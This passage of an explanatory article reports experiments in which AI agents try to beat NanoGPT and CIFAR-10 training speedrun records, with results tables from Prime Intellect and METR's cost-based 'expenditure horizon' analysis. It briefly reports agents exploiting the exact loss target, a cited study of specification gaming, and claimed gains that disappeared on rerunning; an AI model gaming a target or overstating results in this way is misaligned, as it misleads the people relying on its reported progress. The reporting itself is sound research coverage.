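The agents also needed supervision. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules, redirect the search or restart it. In one early intervention, they clarified that the agents should keep beating each new record, not just the original 3,500-step baseline. Claude often said it had run out of ideas and waited for instructions. By Bakouch's account, it was idle about a third of the time, while Codex hardly ever stopped.

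Prime Intellect found the agents very good at sweeping over settings and combining methods, but less reliable in their judgement. They sometimes tried a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, then dropped it when it did badly. The same mistake makes hand-designed optimizers look better or worse than they are. The agents also kept adding components and rarely removed any. When Claude pruned its final recipe and retuned some settings, it saved about 20 more steps, because some components had been hurting performance.

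Another test, NanoGPT-Bench from the company Intology, measures how much human progress agents can repeat without the internet in about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that agents recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months. This fits the objection, although the agents also had much less time than Codex and Claude had in May.

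### The same track without the internet

In August 2026, Prime Intellect repeated its experiment without internet access. It tested 18 models on the step-counting track in 153 runs. Each run used eight H200 GPUs, and some lasted more than eight days.

The agents started from a well-tuned version of Muon. According to a post collected on Backlist, a contributor had reduced the number of steps Muon needed from 3,325 to 3,250 by improving the hyperparameters alone. The post warns that "weak baselines can make any idea look promising". Under Prime Intellect's slightly stricter test, the same configuration needed 3,290 steps. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe would pass that test by luck only about once in a thousand attempts.

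The table shows selected results from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The fourth column gives the share of the gap each model closed between 3,290 steps and the best public claim of 2,600.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
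| Kimi K3, using Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Kimi K3, using its developer's software | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12.3% | 1.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 saved 564 of the 690 steps between the starting point and 2,600, which gives Prime Intellect's figure of 81.7%. Prime Intellect calls 2,600 the human record, but the number comes from a submission that was still open, and Prime Intellect doesn't name the entrant or say whether agents helped. Codex and Claude's work from May was already public, so people could have built on it. The 2,600 is therefore better read as the best public claim than as a measure of what people can do alone.

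The two ends of the gap may also have been measured under different standards. The stricter test raised the starting configuration from 3,250 steps to 3,290. If the 2,600-step recipe also needed 40 more steps, Fable 5 would have closed 87% of the gap.

Random variation makes some of the rankings unreliable. Two runs of the same model with the same software were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 at that point could be due to chance. Its final lead of 194 steps is far larger, but its run was three times as long. When Prime Intellect compared the models' best runs at equal time, experiments or output tokens, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were still ahead of the rest. For most models, the team started at least three runs and continued only the most promising, so the table shows good runs rather than typical ones.

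GPT-5.5's result supports the objection to the May experiment. In August, without access to public submissions, it got only to 3,234 steps, compared with 2,950 in May, when it had access. The comparison isn't controlled, because the August run lasted about a day and the May experiment two weeks. However, Codex had reached only 3,296 in the first round in May, before the agents exchanged notes.

Fable 5 made large improvements without looking up anyone's records, though it could still draw on methods it had learned in training. Prime Intellect found that the successful techniques in every run resembled published ones. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The models seemed slightly more creative without internet access than in a few trial runs where they could search for papers.

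### What separated strong models from weak ones

Prime Intellect reports that almost every model found the same good ideas, but the stronger models were better at testing them. Weak models often rejected a whole family of methods after a run with one seed, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful form of normalization because it had made scaling errors.

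Stronger models tested borderline changes on three seeds and ran a full eight-seed test only when the results justified it. They treated a negative result as valid only for the recipe they had tested. After adding a new component, they retested the older ones and removed any that no longer helped. Opus 5 set a record by retuning one of the optimizer's averaging constants, which it had earlier set aside. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

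The effect of one setting depends on the others, as AlphaGo's developers found, so an agent that permanently rules out a change after one failure can miss good combinations. Karpathy's loop restores the previous version after every failure, so it has the same weakness unless its agent retries old ideas.

Prime Intellect's instructions to the agents included an estimate of the variation between seeds that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation instead of relying on the estimate, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results.

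In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results, because GPUs don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on a shared seed can reveal smaller improvements with the same amount of compute. For example, if changing the seed typically moves the loss by 0.002 but repeating a run moves it by only 0.0003, an improvement of 0.001 that would be hard to see across different seeds is fairly easy to see on the same one.

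Some agents tested ideas in small simulations before using the GPUs. Kimi K3 searched for better coefficients for Muon's Newton–Schulz step, which is meant to make an update equally strong in every direction. In its simulation, the strengths ranged from 0.68 to 1.13 with the standard coefficients and were all within 0.1% of 1 with the new ones. In real training, however, the loss was about 0.002 higher with the new coefficients, and Kimi revised its hypothesis.

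The software around the model seems to matter less than the model. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe software that lets a model keep code and intermediate results in a running Python session. They tested three models on the speedrun with Prime Agent and with other software, and found that the choice of software made little difference to the final records compared with the noise. Several of the researchers work at Prime Intellect, which helped develop Prime Agent, so they had no obvious reason to play down its benefits. Prime Agent did change how the models worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run with it as with Claude Code.

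### The budget at which people become the better buy

A record alone doesn't show whether agents are worth their cost. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. Below it the agent is the better buy, and above it people are. If *a*(*x*) is the agent's percentage speedup after spending *x* dollars, and people need $2,500 for each 1%, the horizon is the value of *x* at which

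*a*(*x*) = *x* / 2,500

Suppose an agent gains 1% in its first $1,000 and nothing afterwards. People gain only 0.4% for $1,000 but reach 1% at $2,500, so the agent's horizon is $2,500. The measure works only if agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. An agent whose curve never fell below the human one would have no horizon.

The $2,500 figure comes mainly from estimates of people's time. Two experienced entrants reported spending 142 hours on six of their records, for improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates to match the entrants' own. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

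These figures are rough. The estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two entrants spent over a year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this time adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24-hour average reported for the six records. The estimate also leaves out the work behind published ideas that entrants borrowed.

METR then ran six models on the wall-clock track, starting from the record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each had up to $10,000 and five days, with continuous access to 32 H100 GPUs. In most runs, experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost, and the rest went to running the models themselves. The two human entrants had spent far less on GPUs. They estimated $3,000 to $4,000 each across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

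Many of the agents' apparent gains came from noise. When METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times, all the progress reported by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

The two best models made real but small improvements, about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Claude's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be acceptable as contributions. Producing that much by hand would cost about $2,250 for Claude's share and $1,250 for GPT-5.5's at METR's rate. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", but especially liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found by studying its training logs. Other changes, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was almost low enough, exploited the exact target.

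The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At $1,000 per 1%, people overtake the agents almost immediately, because the agents' early experiments cost a lot for small gains. At $10,000, the agents look like good value for a whole five-day run. Since the estimate leaves out some human effort, the true horizons are probably longer than those in the middle row. METR thinks more economical experiments would considerably reduce the agents' costs but probably not increase the largest speedup they could find.

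These gains are much smaller than Fable 5's 17% reduction in steps, partly because the two experiments had very different starting points. METR's agents started from the result of almost two years of work by dozens of people, including the four records that credit an agent. The agents in the August experiment started from a tuned version of one optimizer, so they could still add many published improvements. METR also didn't test Fable 5 or Opus 5, which both did much better than Opus 4.8 in August. It didn't test people working with agents either, and they might do better than people or agents alone.

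### Combining known methods and inventing new ones

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested only whether agents could reproduce 19 existing human speedrun records, sometimes with hints. A year later, agents were setting records of their own, though it is less clear whether they can invent methods.

A speedrun on the CIFAR-10 image dataset offers some evidence that language-model agents can improve on the best existing solution. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable did so with a new approach based on progressive resizing, in which the network trains on images of different sizes. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made minor changes to an older solution. Progressive resizing was already well known, so Fable's contribution was a new use of an existing idea rather than an invention on the scale of the Muon optimizer.

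Prime Intellect reports that, in the optimizer experiments, the agents could not get any of their ideas from May's novelty round to work. The records came instead from combining, retuning and retesting methods similar to published ones. After the August runs, Prime Intellect still found it hard to tell whether the lack of new ideas was due to the speedrun's format or a real limit of the models.

Bakouch suggests a setup better suited to discovery. Several models would propose ideas, the speedrun would score them, and a separate judge would assess their quality. The team could then test the most promising methods on larger networks with more data, while people helped steer the search. As of July 2026, the team had only begun to try this.
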